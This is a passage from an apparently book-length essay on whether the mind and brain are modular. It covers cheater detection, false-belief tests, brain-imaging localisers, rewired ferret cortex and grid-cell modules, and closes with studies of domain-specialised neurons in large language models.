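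Stone and colleagues answer that damage to either of the two brain regions alone can impair people's understanding of thoughts and feelings but does not seem to impair cheater detection. To support this reply, they would need a patient who misread other people's minds and still caught cheats. R.B. and B.G. caught cheats, but they also did almost perfectly on the tests of understanding minds. *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, a brain-imaging study by Ermer, Guerin and colleagues (2006), also fits Prinz's suggestion, because reasoning about exchange engaged areas associated with understanding minds and reasoning about precautions did not. R.M.'s case is therefore good evidence that social reasoning uses something that reasoning about hazards does not, but weaker evidence that this is a mechanism for exchange alone.

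### Understanding other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what people believe, want and intend, and so predict what they will do. Some psychologists think the mind has an evolved mechanism dedicated to it, and much of their evidence comes from research on autism. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. To answer "in the basket", a child has to recognise that Sally has a false belief.

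Among typically developing children, who were about four and a half on average, 23 of 27 passed (85%), as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome (86%). Only 4 of 20 autistic children passed (20%), although they were older than the children with Down's syndrome and scored higher on language tests. All the children could say where the marble really was and where it had been at first, so the autistic children had followed the story. The researchers concluded that autism can impair theory of mind without impairing general intelligence to the same degree.

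But autism affects more than theory of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that problems with understanding minds occur together with differences in sensory processing and problems in executive function, which includes planning and holding back an obvious response. Sally's task requires holding back because the child knows where the marble is and must not point there. Leslie and Laila Thaiss tested this explanation in 1992. In their test, a camera photographs an object, the object moves, and the child has to say where it is in the photograph. The child must again give a location other than the object's current one, yet most autistic children who failed the question about beliefs got the photograph right. This makes it less likely that they failed the belief question simply because they couldn't hold back. The two tasks don't match perfectly, however, because Sally's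 belief is false and the photograph is only out of date.

Even a difficulty limited to reasoning about other people's minds would not show that evolution built a mechanism dedicated to it. In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported that most of the deaf children they tested, who came largely from hearing families and had learned to sign late, also failed a false-belief test. These children did not have autism, but they had missed years of conversation about what people think. Either theory of mind is largely learned, or an innate mechanism for it needs a lot of conversation to develop.

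### Double dissociation

R.M. shows a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. The usual objection is that one task may be harder, so any damage affects it first. Researchers can rule this out with a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another shows the reverse. Neither task can then be harder for everyone, so some part of the brain must matter more to A, and another part more to B.

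Stone and colleagues wrote that a patient who reasoned badly about precautions but well about exchange would considerably strengthen their case. Cosmides and Tooby cite evidence of a different contrast. People with schizophrenia did badly on general tests of logic but caught cheats as well as other hospital patients did. Together with R.M.'s results, this suggests that cheater detection and general reasoning can each be impaired without the other. But the schizophrenia study was a 1987 undergraduate thesis, and most people find problems about cheating easy, so a general impairment might lower scores only on harder tests.

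Two later patients together suggest that theory of mind is not just executive function applied to people. In 2001, Cordelia Fine and colleagues described a man with early damage to his left amygdala who did very badly on tests of theory of mind but normally on tests of executive function. In 2004, Chris Bird and colleagues described a woman whose stroke had damaged the middle of both frontal lobes. She had trouble with planning and memory but no significant difficulty with theory of mind. However, the two patients took different tests, and the man also had diagnoses of schizophrenia and Asperger's syndrome, so the amygdala damage may not have been the only cause of his difficulties.

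A double dissociation also leaves open where the separate parts came from. Some people with brain damage can no longer read but still understand speech, and others can no longer understand spoken words but still read, even though evolution never selected for reading. Nor does a double dissociation show that a part does only one job. In the 1990s David Plaut and Tim Shallice trained an artificial network to get from written words to their meanings. Damage in one place hurt its reading of abstract words more, and severe damage in another place hurt its reading of concrete words more. The network used both places for both kinds of word, though it depended on them to different degrees, so neither place was a module for abstract or concrete words.

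### Abilities that rise and fall together

As Egeland noted, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Cristina Rabaglia, Gary Marcus and Sean Lane presented this in 2011 as a problem for the idea that high-level thinking depends on separate modules.

Carruthers allows modules to share parts, which can reconcile modularity with the correlations between test scores. Suppose two tests each depend on ten components, three of which they share. If a person's score on each test is the sum of its components, and the components vary independently and by equal amounts, the two scores will have a correlation of 3/10. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such overlaps can make every test correlate with every other, even when no component contributes to all of them.

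If this reply allows any amount of sharing, modules are compatible with any positive correlation, so the correlations no longer help to test for them. Heavy sharing also leaves less for each specialized module to do. The same reasoning applies to R.M., whose difficulties with exchange and with understanding other minds might both come from damage to a component that the two abilities share. Prinz's objection would then not rule out a mechanism for exchange, but much of that mechanism would serve social understanding in general.

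Correlations also reveal only the parts of the mind that vary from person to person, so a cheater detector that worked equally well in everybody would not affect them. A better test is whether catching cheats depends less on general ability than other reasoning does. In 1998 Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students who solved descriptive versions of the selection task had clearly higher scores on a university entrance exam than students who did not. The difference was much smaller for rules about conduct, such as a minimum age for drinking. This could mean that rules of conduct engage a more specialised mechanism, or that such problems are easy enough for students of any ability to solve.

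### One law of learning in bees, goldfish and people

Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, think that research on associative learning makes an "unassailable case" for general mechanisms. One simple rule, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, describes how honeybees learn where to forage, how goldfish learn to avoid danger and how people judge causes:

Δ*V* = *k*(λ − *V*)

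*V* is how strongly the signals present already predict an event, such as food, λ is the strongest prediction the event can support, Δ*V* is the change after one trial, and *k* is the speed of learning. If *k* is 0.2, λ is 1 and *V* starts at 0, the prediction rises to 0.2 after one trial, 0.36 after two and 0.488 after three. Animals therefore learn most when they are most surprised. If an animal already expects food when it sees a light, λ − *V* is close to zero, so the rule also explains why the animal learns almost nothing about a tone that experimenters later add to the light.

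Cosmides and Tooby deny that this makes conditioning general-purpose, because they think it evolved for foraging and avoiding predators. But they accept that it works on information from many different domains, so it is general in the sense that matters here. Their better argument is that conditioning cannot be enough to produce social exchange, because every animal species can learn by conditioning but very few exchange favours.

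Learning can follow one law and still form some associations more readily than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water together with flashes and clicks. Rats that were then made ill avoided the taste, while rats that received shocks avoided the flashes and clicks. The same equation can describe both groups if *k* is high for taste and illness and low for taste and shock. A common law also doesn't show that there is a single learning mechanism, since a brain could have many copies of the same mechanism.

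### Separating exchange from relevance

To decide between Sperber's account and Cosmides and Tooby's, experimenters would need problems that differ in whether they involve exchange but not in how interesting the exceptions are. For example, a biologist might be checking the rule that every bright red frog in a forest is poisonous, because a harmless one would be a remarkable discovery. One group could rate how much the exception matters and how easily it comes to mind, and the experimenters could match the frog story with a story about cheating that got the same ratings. If a second group solved both problems equally well, relevance would explain most of the original results. If they still did better at catching cheats, and lost that advantage only when the violation was an accident, that would be strong evidence against Sperber's account.

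Researchers could then give patients the same pair of stories. A patient who understood other people's intentions in stories unrelated to exchange and solved the frog problem, but still missed cheats, would answer Prinz's objection in a way that R.M.'s case cannot. A patient with the opposite pattern would complete the double dissociation.

None of this would show whether the mechanism evolved for exchange or whether people learn it. Researchers could test this by teaching children an unfamiliar game with a new kind of violation, unrelated to cheating or danger. If a few months of ordinary play made the children quick to spot that violation in new stories, and selective about which cases counted, a general learning mechanism could plausibly have produced the adult skill at catching cheats. If they were still slow and recognized the violation mainly in familiar examples after far more practice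 than three-year-olds get with bargains, the case for an evolved, specialized mechanism would be much stronger.

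## Whether brain specialisation is built in or learned

The patch of visual cortex that responds to written words becomes specialised through learning, so a specialised region in an adult brain is not necessarily built in. Researchers can use scans and recordings to measure how specialised adult brain regions are, but to find out where the specialisation comes from, they need to study animals or people with unusual early lives.

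### How a localiser works

A localiser is a short task done in a brain scanner that lets researchers find a particular region in each person's brain. *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual one for language. A person reads strings of 12 words, shown one at a time for 450 milliseconds each. Some strings are sentences, and others are made of pronounceable nonsense words such as "bizby" and "mape". After each string, the person presses a button when a drawing of a hand appears, which helps her stay alert. The two kinds of string alternate in blocks of 18 seconds, and the whole task takes about 12 minutes.

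A computer then divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and estimates how much more active each one was for sentences than for nonsense. Areas that only process print show little difference, because both conditions involve looking at letters. The researchers keep the voxels with the largest difference and can then measure them while the same person does something else, such as arithmetic.

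Some researchers study specialised brain regions in one person at a time because the exact position of these regions varies between people. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, point out that a given spot in an averaged brain may belong to a language region in one person and to a neighbouring region in another. Averaging can therefore make two specialised regions look like one that does both jobs.

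Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues used a localiser in 1997 to find the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain. In 12 of 15 people it responded more strongly to faces than to common objects, and in further tests it preferred faces to houses and to hands. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), Evelina Fedorenko worked with Kanwisher as a student and wanted to find the same thing for language. Neuroscientists now have localisers for four networks that support thinking and language:

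| Network | What people do in the scanner | Comparison task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Read sentences | Read nonsense words |
| Multiple demand (difficult problems of many kinds) | Remember eight squares that lit up in a grid | Remember four |
| Theory of mind | Read about somebody's false belief | Read about an out-of-date photograph |
| Intuitive physics | Judge where a tower of blocks will fall | Compare the colours of the blocks |

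Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) say in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that virtually every neurotypical brain has the same broad layout. They also report a similar four-way division in LLMs.

The language network is the best-studied of the four. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* reports that its regions, with one exception, did not respond to arithmetic, working memory tasks or the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink in which a different colour word is printed. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* found strong responses when 52 people read sentences under each of six sets of instructions. The multiple demand network, by contrast, responded to both sentences and nonsense whenever people had a task to do. It is close to what Fodor called a horizontal faculty, so adult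 brains seem to contain both kinds of faculty he described.

Studies of brain damage support the same conclusion. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* cites many studies in which damage to the language network impaired language and nothing else. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men who had lost most of their grammar but could still do sums, including sums with brackets. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, conclude from evidence of this kind that language and thought can each survive without the other. This challenges Carruthers's view that people use sentences to combine what different modules produce. He could answer that sums stay within one subject, so they don't require this kind of combining. A patient with almost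 no grammar who could still combine the shape of a room with the colour of its wall would be stronger evidence against him.

### Is the language network an artefact?

In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) call the localiser method circular because it selects regions that respond more to sentences than to nonsense, then finds that those regions respond to language. They add that averaging over many kinds of sentence and many thousands of voxels makes the language network look more isolated than it is, and that everyday language also involves gestures and other people.

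The evidence from arithmetic is not circular, because a region that the localiser picks out for preferring sentences could still have responded to sums. Researchers can also find the network without a language task. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization of multiple specialized large-scale distributed networks* looked for regions whose activity rises and falls together, and found a network that overlapped in detail with the one a localiser picked out.

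The complaint about daily life is fairer. Wolna and colleagues searched the whole brain in 772 people and found 17 areas outside the classic network that respond to both written and spoken language, including parts of the hippocampus and cerebellum. Most of these areas responded more to language than to a hard memory task. Language is therefore more scattered than the textbooks suggested, though they calculate that the extended network takes up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter. Other areas could still help with language while doing other work, and a search for selective areas would miss them.

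### Reusing old parts

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued in 2010 that such sharing is normal, and that the brain acquires new abilities mainly by reusing existing circuits. He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in 11 domains, such as vision, language, memory and reasoning. A typical large region of cortex was active in nine of the domains. When he divided the cortex into about a thousand small patches, a typical patch was still active in more than four.

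These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that each patch of cortex serves one subject. But they combine results from different people's brains, which causes the blurring that Fedorenko and colleagues describe. Even where the overlap is real, a patch may be specialised for a single operation, such as keeping things in order, that many subjects require.

Anderson and Finlay (2014), in *Allocating structure to function*, offer evidence that averaging cannot explain, because it concerns single cells. In the worm *C. elegans*, ASH neurons can make the animal flee from something harmful or join a group, depending on which chemical signals are active. A well-fed worm relies almost entirely on ASH to avoid the smell of octanol, but after an hour without food it relies on three types of neuron. Anderson and Finlay found few dedicated circuits even where they would most expect them, in simple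 animals with a handful of behaviours that matter for survival. However, a worm with 302 neurons has more need to reuse them than a person with 86 billion.

### A map of the working mouse brain

Researchers have now recorded the activity of single neurons across most of a mammal's brain. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience laboratories, trained 139 mice to watch for a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turn a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The mice received a drop of water for each correct turn. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 279 brain areas, all analysed in the same way.

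In the first tenth of a second after the patch appeared, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right once the researchers had allowed for the mouse's choice and expectations. Even in visual cortex the share was no more than about 10%, perhaps because many neurons there responded to other parts of the scene. About 4% of neurons signalled which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel, and the strongest signals came from the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. By contrast, the researchers could work out the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of 201 areas, and could tell from almost any area whether the mouse had just received water.

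Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a model in which only a few systems serve a given behaviour. If "serve" means "contribute to", the results do not establish this, because an area may carry signals about a movement without helping to produce it. As the researchers mention, experimenters have sometimes silenced areas that carry such signals and seen little change in behaviour. The reward signals may also reflect licking.

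The survey is better evidence about encapsulation, because information about the animal's own movements evidently reaches most of the brain, though the areas that receive it may not use it. The survey provides very little evidence about domain specificity, because every mouse did the same task. To learn whether an area handles one subject or several, researchers would have to record from it while the animal also did other things, such as looking for a mate, hiding from a hawk and finding its way home.

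### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Experiments on ferrets suggest that the job of auditory cortex isn't fixed in advance, because it can process signals from the eyes. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues removed the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex, in newborn ferrets, and fibres from the eye grew into it instead. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that many neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets rewired this way responded to lines at a particular angle, about as precisely as neurons in visual cortex do. Neurons that preferred the same angle also clustered together, as they do in visual cortex.

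Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether such ferrets could see. They rewired only one side of the brain, and trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light on the side that the normal hemisphere handles. When the researchers then showed lights that only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. They apparently perceived the signals as visual, even though the signals arrived in auditory cortex.

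Nativists can point out that the map of angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, that the connections between clusters were less regular, and that the ferrets could not make out stripes as fine as those they saw through the normal pathway. We would expect these flaws in tissue that evolved to process sound. But the fibres that take the detour seem to come mostly from retinal cells with poor resolution, so some of the blur may come from the signal rather than the cortex. The experiment is strong evidence that input shapes early sensory cortex. It is much less informative about regions that deal with faces or other minds, since hearing and vision may both start with the same general-purpose sorting of signals.

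### Visual cortex without sight

People who are born blind provide a natural version of the experiment. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and his colleagues found that visual cortex becomes active when blind people read Braille. This activity helps them read. When Leonardo Cohen and his colleagues disrupted visual cortex with magnetic pulses in 1997, people who had been blind from an early age made more mistakes with Braille, while sighted people feeling raised letters did not. Visual cortex presumably did not evolve to process grammar, but in 2011 Marina Bedny and her colleagues reported that parts of it in people born blind respond more to spoken sentences than to lists of words, much as the language network does.

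Other parts of the visual system keep roughly their usual function. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and his colleagues had people born blind feel 3D-printed models. Faces produced a stronger response than chairs, hands or mazes in roughly the place where sighted people have their face area. A nativist would say that the region was specialised for faces from the start, whichever sense supplied them. On the other view, the region came to specialise in faces through a lifetime of knowing people, and its connections to the rest of the brain, perhaps to areas that deal with people, made it the most suitable region to do so. Both explanations need something built in, but only the first needs it to be specific to faces.

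### Monkeys that never saw a face

Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues tested that point in a 2017 study. They raised three monkeys by hand, and all the carers wore welder's masks, so the monkeys saw plenty of hands, toys and bottles but no faces. Scans showed that the monkeys had regions that responded most strongly to hands and the usual maps of the visual field, but none of the face regions that ordinary monkeys have by the same age. In photographs, they looked more at hands than at faces, whereas ordinary monkeys looked at the faces.

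That last finding conflicts with the earlier experiment that Zador cites, in which monkeys with no experience of faces preferred them at first sight. The newer study had only three deprived monkeys, too few to settle whether the preference is innate. It is stronger evidence about the face regions, because the monkeys' hand regions were normal, which shows that their visual systems had not simply failed to develop.

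A nativist can still reply that an innate structure may be lost without use. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for its first few months, and most neurons in its visual cortex stopped responding to that eye, although many respond to both eyes in newborn kittens that have never seen anything. Since deprivation can destroy what was there at birth, it matters what very young brains do before they have had much experience. In 2022 Heather Kosakowski and her colleagues reported that babies between two and nine months old already have regions that prefer faces, in the same places as adults. This counts against the view that the area takes years of practice to develop. But a two-month-old has been awake for hundreds of hours, and a good part of what she has seen is her parents' faces, so the preference could still be learned.

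### Why the same places in nearly everyone?

Another good argument for nativism is that the face area and the language network are in roughly the same places in almost everybody, which would be odd if experience decided what each piece of cortex does. The Scientist's *Same Parts of the Brain Control Processing of Dozens of Languages* describes a study of native speakers of 45 languages from 12 families, whose language networks were much alike despite their different upbringings.

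This argument is inconclusive, because shared wiring and shared habits of looking can also put a learned specialisation in the same place in everyone. The word area is learned, yet it is in nearly the same place in every reader, including readers of Chinese. In a 2016 study, Zeynep Saygin and her colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. At five the future word area did not yet respond selectively to words, but the researchers could predict its position in each child from the pattern of its connections. In a 2019 study, researchers scanned adults who had spent much of their childhood playing Pokémon on a small handheld screen. Patches of their visual cortex, in a consistent place across players, responded selectively to Pokémon characters. The researchers suggested that the location was consistent because the players had always seen the characters small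 and in the centre of their view.

The language network is not always in the same place, either. Fedorenko and colleagues report that when a stroke damages the left hemisphere in early childhood, a language network can develop in the right one, with no discernible effect on how well the person uses language. An adult with similar damage usually has lasting trouble with language. So the usual left-hemisphere regions are not the only ones that can support language. However, the replacement network tends to occupy the mirror-image regions in the right hemisphere, which suggests that a few regions are much better suited to language than the rest.

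### Sharp boundaries from smooth gradients

Separate parts can form in the brain without learning, even if the genes don't contain a plan for each one. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) shows this mathematically, though both sides have tended to assume otherwise. The paper's main example is grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that help an animal keep track of where it is. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular grid across the floor. Along the strip of tissue where these cells lie, properties such as how quickly the neurons respond change gradually, but the grid spacing stays the same over a long stretch and then jumps. Cells that share a spacing form a module. In one animal the four spacings were 38.8, 48.4, 65.0 and 98.4 centimetres.

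In the model, each neuron affects only its neighbours, through two interactions. The first gets steadily wider from one end of the strip to the other, and alone it produces a grid whose spacing also changes steadily, with no modules. The second has the same width, *d*, everywhere and favours a set of separate spacings, roughly *d* divided by a whole number. Suppose these are 60, 40 and 30 units, and the spacing that the first interaction would produce alone falls gradually from 60 to 30. The grid's actual spacing stays at 60 until that value is close enough to 40, then jumps to 40, and later jumps to 30. Khona and colleagues call this peak selection.

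The model also predicts how neighbouring spacings compare:

λₘ/λₘ₊₁ = (*m* + 1 + φ/2π) / (*m* + φ/2π)

Here λₘ is the spacing of module *m*, and φ is a number that depends on the shape of the fixed interaction. If φ is zero, the ratios are 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4 (1.5, 1.33 and 1.25). The animal's ratios were 1.51, 1.34 and 1.25. The researchers chose the value of φ that fitted best, but adjusting one number cannot by itself make three ratios match. The ratios do not depend on the size of the brain or the exact shape of the gradient. In simulations, a strip of 8,000 neurons formed the same number of modules as a strip of 3,000, but the modules were larger.

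*A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (2018) describes an earlier model that also produces separate modules from a smooth gradient, but with excitatory connections along the strip. Experimenters could distinguish the two models by silencing one module. Khona and colleagues predict that the other modules would be unaffected, whereas in the earlier model the disturbance should spread to them. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* quotes Khona as saying that there "might be no gene or intrinsic cell property that jumps" where the grid spacing jumps.

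This removes one reason to think that innate modules would need a long list of instructions, which is also the worry behind the argument from genome size. It doesn't directly support the view that modules are learned, because the model's connections are set in advance and nothing in it learns. Grid modules are also an easy case because they all do the same job at different scales, while a face area and a language network do different jobs. Peak selection could explain the sharp border between two regions, but not why one of them deals with faces.

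### Four properties that come apart

Many arguments about modules wrongly treat evidence for one property as evidence for another. A part of the brain is functionally specialised to the extent that it contributes more to some tasks than to others, and localised if it sits in one place. The multiple demand network is localised, in that it occupies much the same regions in everyone, but it works on problems of every kind. Wolna's extended language network is specialised but spread across more than a dozen places.

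The word area is specialised and localised but not innate. Scans provide the least evidence about encapsulation, because a localiser shows when a region is active but not what information it can use. The language network may not respond to arithmetic and still use what the listener knows about the speaker, and Fedorenko and colleagues think that general knowledge does influence how people interpret sentences. The network is a good candidate for a module on Coltheart's definition, which requires only domain specificity. We need experiments like the one with the shoe and the axle to tell whether it is also a module in Fodor's sense.

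### A fair rival for faces

The mask experiment with monkeys shows that face regions need experience of faces, but not whether the brain is predisposed to develop regions for faces over other things. To test this, experimenters could have the people who feed and play with one group of monkeys cover their faces with helmets. Each helmet would have its own arrangement of coloured shapes that looked nothing like a face, and the monkeys would have to tell the helmets apart to know who was friendly. A second group would see ordinary faces for the same number of hours, at the same distance and with the same rewards.

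If a brain region specialised for helmets appeared as early as the face region does, in the same place and with as strong a preference, the tissue would be for whatever a young monkey most needs to recognise, and evolution would have had to supply little more than the wiring and the monkey's interest. If the helmet region appeared months later, was weak or never formed, the nativists would be right about faces. Researchers would then have to ask the same question about language and understanding other minds, where they cannot control what children experience and the answer might differ.

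## Whether trained neural networks become modular

Researchers can choose all the data a neural network learns from, whereas nobody can control everything a child sees and hears. They can also record every unit in the network and disable any of them as often as they like. A transformer starts training with random connection weights. Its designers decide how many layers it has, but they don't set aside a part for grammar, arithmetic or other people's feelings. If such parts exist after training, learning produced them. Researchers look in these networks for the kind of functional specialisation that scans show in brains. A specialised group of units is a module in a loose sense, but it isn't an evolved specialist and need not be encapsulated.

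Researchers found early signs of specialisation in small networks. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a simple network on many cognitive tasks and found sets of units that were active during only one of them. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise both faces and objects learned to use largely separate units for each. But in 2020 Róbert Csordás and colleagues worked out which weights a network needs for each function and found that common networks tend not to reuse their parts, so a network that needs the same operation in two places may learn it twice.

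### Forty-six tasks in six language models

The four-way division that Han and colleagues reported in LLMs comes from the broadest study so far. They used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), 9 on physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and 9 on social reasoning, such as what somebody feels or wants. They tested six models from four families, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. All six date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than today's best models.

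Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers wanted to know which neurons make the difference. (A neuron here is a unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately.) They could have swapped one neuron's activation at a time from one prompt to the other and watched the answer, but these models have between 1.3 million and 2.5 million neurons. They used attribution patching instead, which estimates the effect of every swap at once:

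attributionᵢ = (*z*ᵢ,original − *z*ᵢ,alternative) × ∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, a number for how strongly it responds, and *L* measures how much the model favors the right answer over the wrong one, in this case "are" over "is". Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", a difference of 2. The researchers then calculate the gradient, which is how fast *L* changes as that activation changes. If *L* rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation, the neuron scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which means that giving it its "key" value would lower *L* by about 0.8. A neuron scores zero if it responds equally to both prompts, however much it influences the verb, or if it detects the plural but has no effect on the verb.

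Han and colleagues added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They then compared the lists for every two tasks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two lists of 1,000 neurons each, an index of 12.9% would mean about 229 shared neurons (229/1,771), and 3.0% would mean about 58 (58/1,942).

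Two random lists of 1,000 neurons, drawn from a million, would share about one neuron. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more important neurons than chance would produce, but many fewer than tasks in the same domain. Even two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their most important neurons.

Grouping the tasks only by how much their neurons overlapped produced groups close to the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. Computer code shared neurons with arithmetic rather than with English sentences, even though it is text with a strict grammar. In people too, reading code relies mainly on the brain network for difficult problems.

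### What happens when the neurons are disabled

Attribution patching assumes that the model's preference keeps changing at the same rate throughout the swap, which is only roughly true, so Han and colleagues tested the neurons directly by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, gave the model a different task, and set those neurons to the values they would have had on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

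| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy could be due to chance. Social tasks may not form a clearly separate group. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports suggestive evidence that language models use shared mechanisms for theory of mind and for working out what a speaker means, but adds that both may also draw on more general abilities.

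The size of the losses depends heavily on the method. Swapping in values from the other prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers set the neurons to their average values instead, which they did in one of the six models, the loss fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 within formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Tasks in the same domain still lost more than other tasks, so the specialisation is real. But the model could evidently get most answers right without these neurons, so they are less essential than the figure of 25.9 suggests.

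The result also depends on how many of the top-ranked neurons are counted. Overlap is 5.4 times as high within domains as across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high (14.1% against 10.2%) for the top 5%. A small core of neurons is strongly specialised, and a much larger number contribute a little to many kinds of task.

### Shared words or shared reasoning?

Physical problems contain words like "iron" and "water", and social problems contain words like "friend" and "feeling". Neurons that respond to such words could produce the four groups without doing any reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It represents the meanings of words reasonably well but cannot solve most of the problems.

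A pair counted as correct only if the model got both prompts right, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on language and between 3% and 9% on the three kinds of reasoning. It did worse than guessing on reasoning because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning from one another. If vocabulary were enough to produce the four groups, GPT-2 should have shown them.

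However, GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six main models, so it differs from them in much more than its ability to solve the problems. A better comparison would use copies of one large model saved at different points in training, to see whether the groups appear when the abilities do.

The researchers also measured how similar the prompts were, using several standard measures of vocabulary and meaning. The measure that best matched the four domains compares the meanings of whole sentences. It scored 0.39, half the score for neurons. Two tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. But this extra sharing was about a third as large with the sentence measure as with the simplest vocabulary measure, so similar content probably accounts for some of the overlap.

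The layout of the tasks may also account for some of this. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. The researchers could check this by putting some social problems into the physical template and physical problems into several others. If the neurons involved still depended on the subject and not the template, that would rule out layout as an explanation.

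### Specialised but not sealed off

Han and colleagues assigned each task to a domain by judging which brain network it ought to engage. Many of the tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner, so the match between models and brains rests partly on well-informed guesses about the brain. The study also covered only feed-forward neurons, at the last position before the answer. It left out the attention heads, which carry information between positions, so two domains could use different neurons and still depend on the same heads.

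The specialised neurons are not Fodor modules either. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total that later layers read, so the wiring allows a neuron for physical reasoning to use information about grammar or someone's motives. The neuron might still not use that information, just as the visual system does not use a viewer's knowledge that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal in length.

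To find out, researchers could tell a model that iron floats in a certain story, and ask what happens to an iron chain dropped into a pool. They would need to examine the physical-reasoning neurons as well as the answer. If those neurons still supported "sinks" while later layers changed the answer to "floats", the model would have something like a perceptual illusion. If the neurons supported "floats" straight away, they would be specialised but able to use new information, which is what Barrett and Kurzban expect of most mental mechanisms.

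### Mixed results in smaller models

Earlier work found clear specialisation for language and much less for reasoning. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the localiser, a method from brain research for finding language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words, then picked the 1% of units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the nonsense. In all ten models, disabling these units badly damaged performance on language tests, while disabling the same number of random units had little effect. Given "The quick brown fox", one model with its language units disabled continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

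They then looked for reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. Disabling the reasoning units had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and disabling the social units did so in only four. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and may have been too weak to develop such units. The method may also be at fault, because a unit can be more active during hard sums without helping to solve them, whereas attribution patching considers only neurons that affect the answer. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites a similar failure, in which neurons that responded more to one human language than to others had almost no specific role in producing it.

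AlKhamissi and colleagues also concluded that a model without its language units cannot do any task put to it in words. Han and colleagues found almost the opposite. Disabling the language neurons they identified lowered scores on other tasks by half a point at most. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer a likely explanation. AlKhamissi and colleagues set the units to zero. Units seldom have that value in normal use, so this can disrupt a model whatever the units do. A few units in each layer also have activations up to 20 times larger than the rest. Comparing activation levels to find language units tends to select these, and even storing their values imprecisely ruins a model's performance. Some of the damage AlKhamissi and colleagues saw may therefore have had nothing to do with language.

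### When different connections can do the same job

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in five models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of connections between components that is enough for a task. To test one, they leave its connections alone and give all the others the values they would have on the other prompt of a pair. They measure the result as

*F* = (*m*꜀ − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀)

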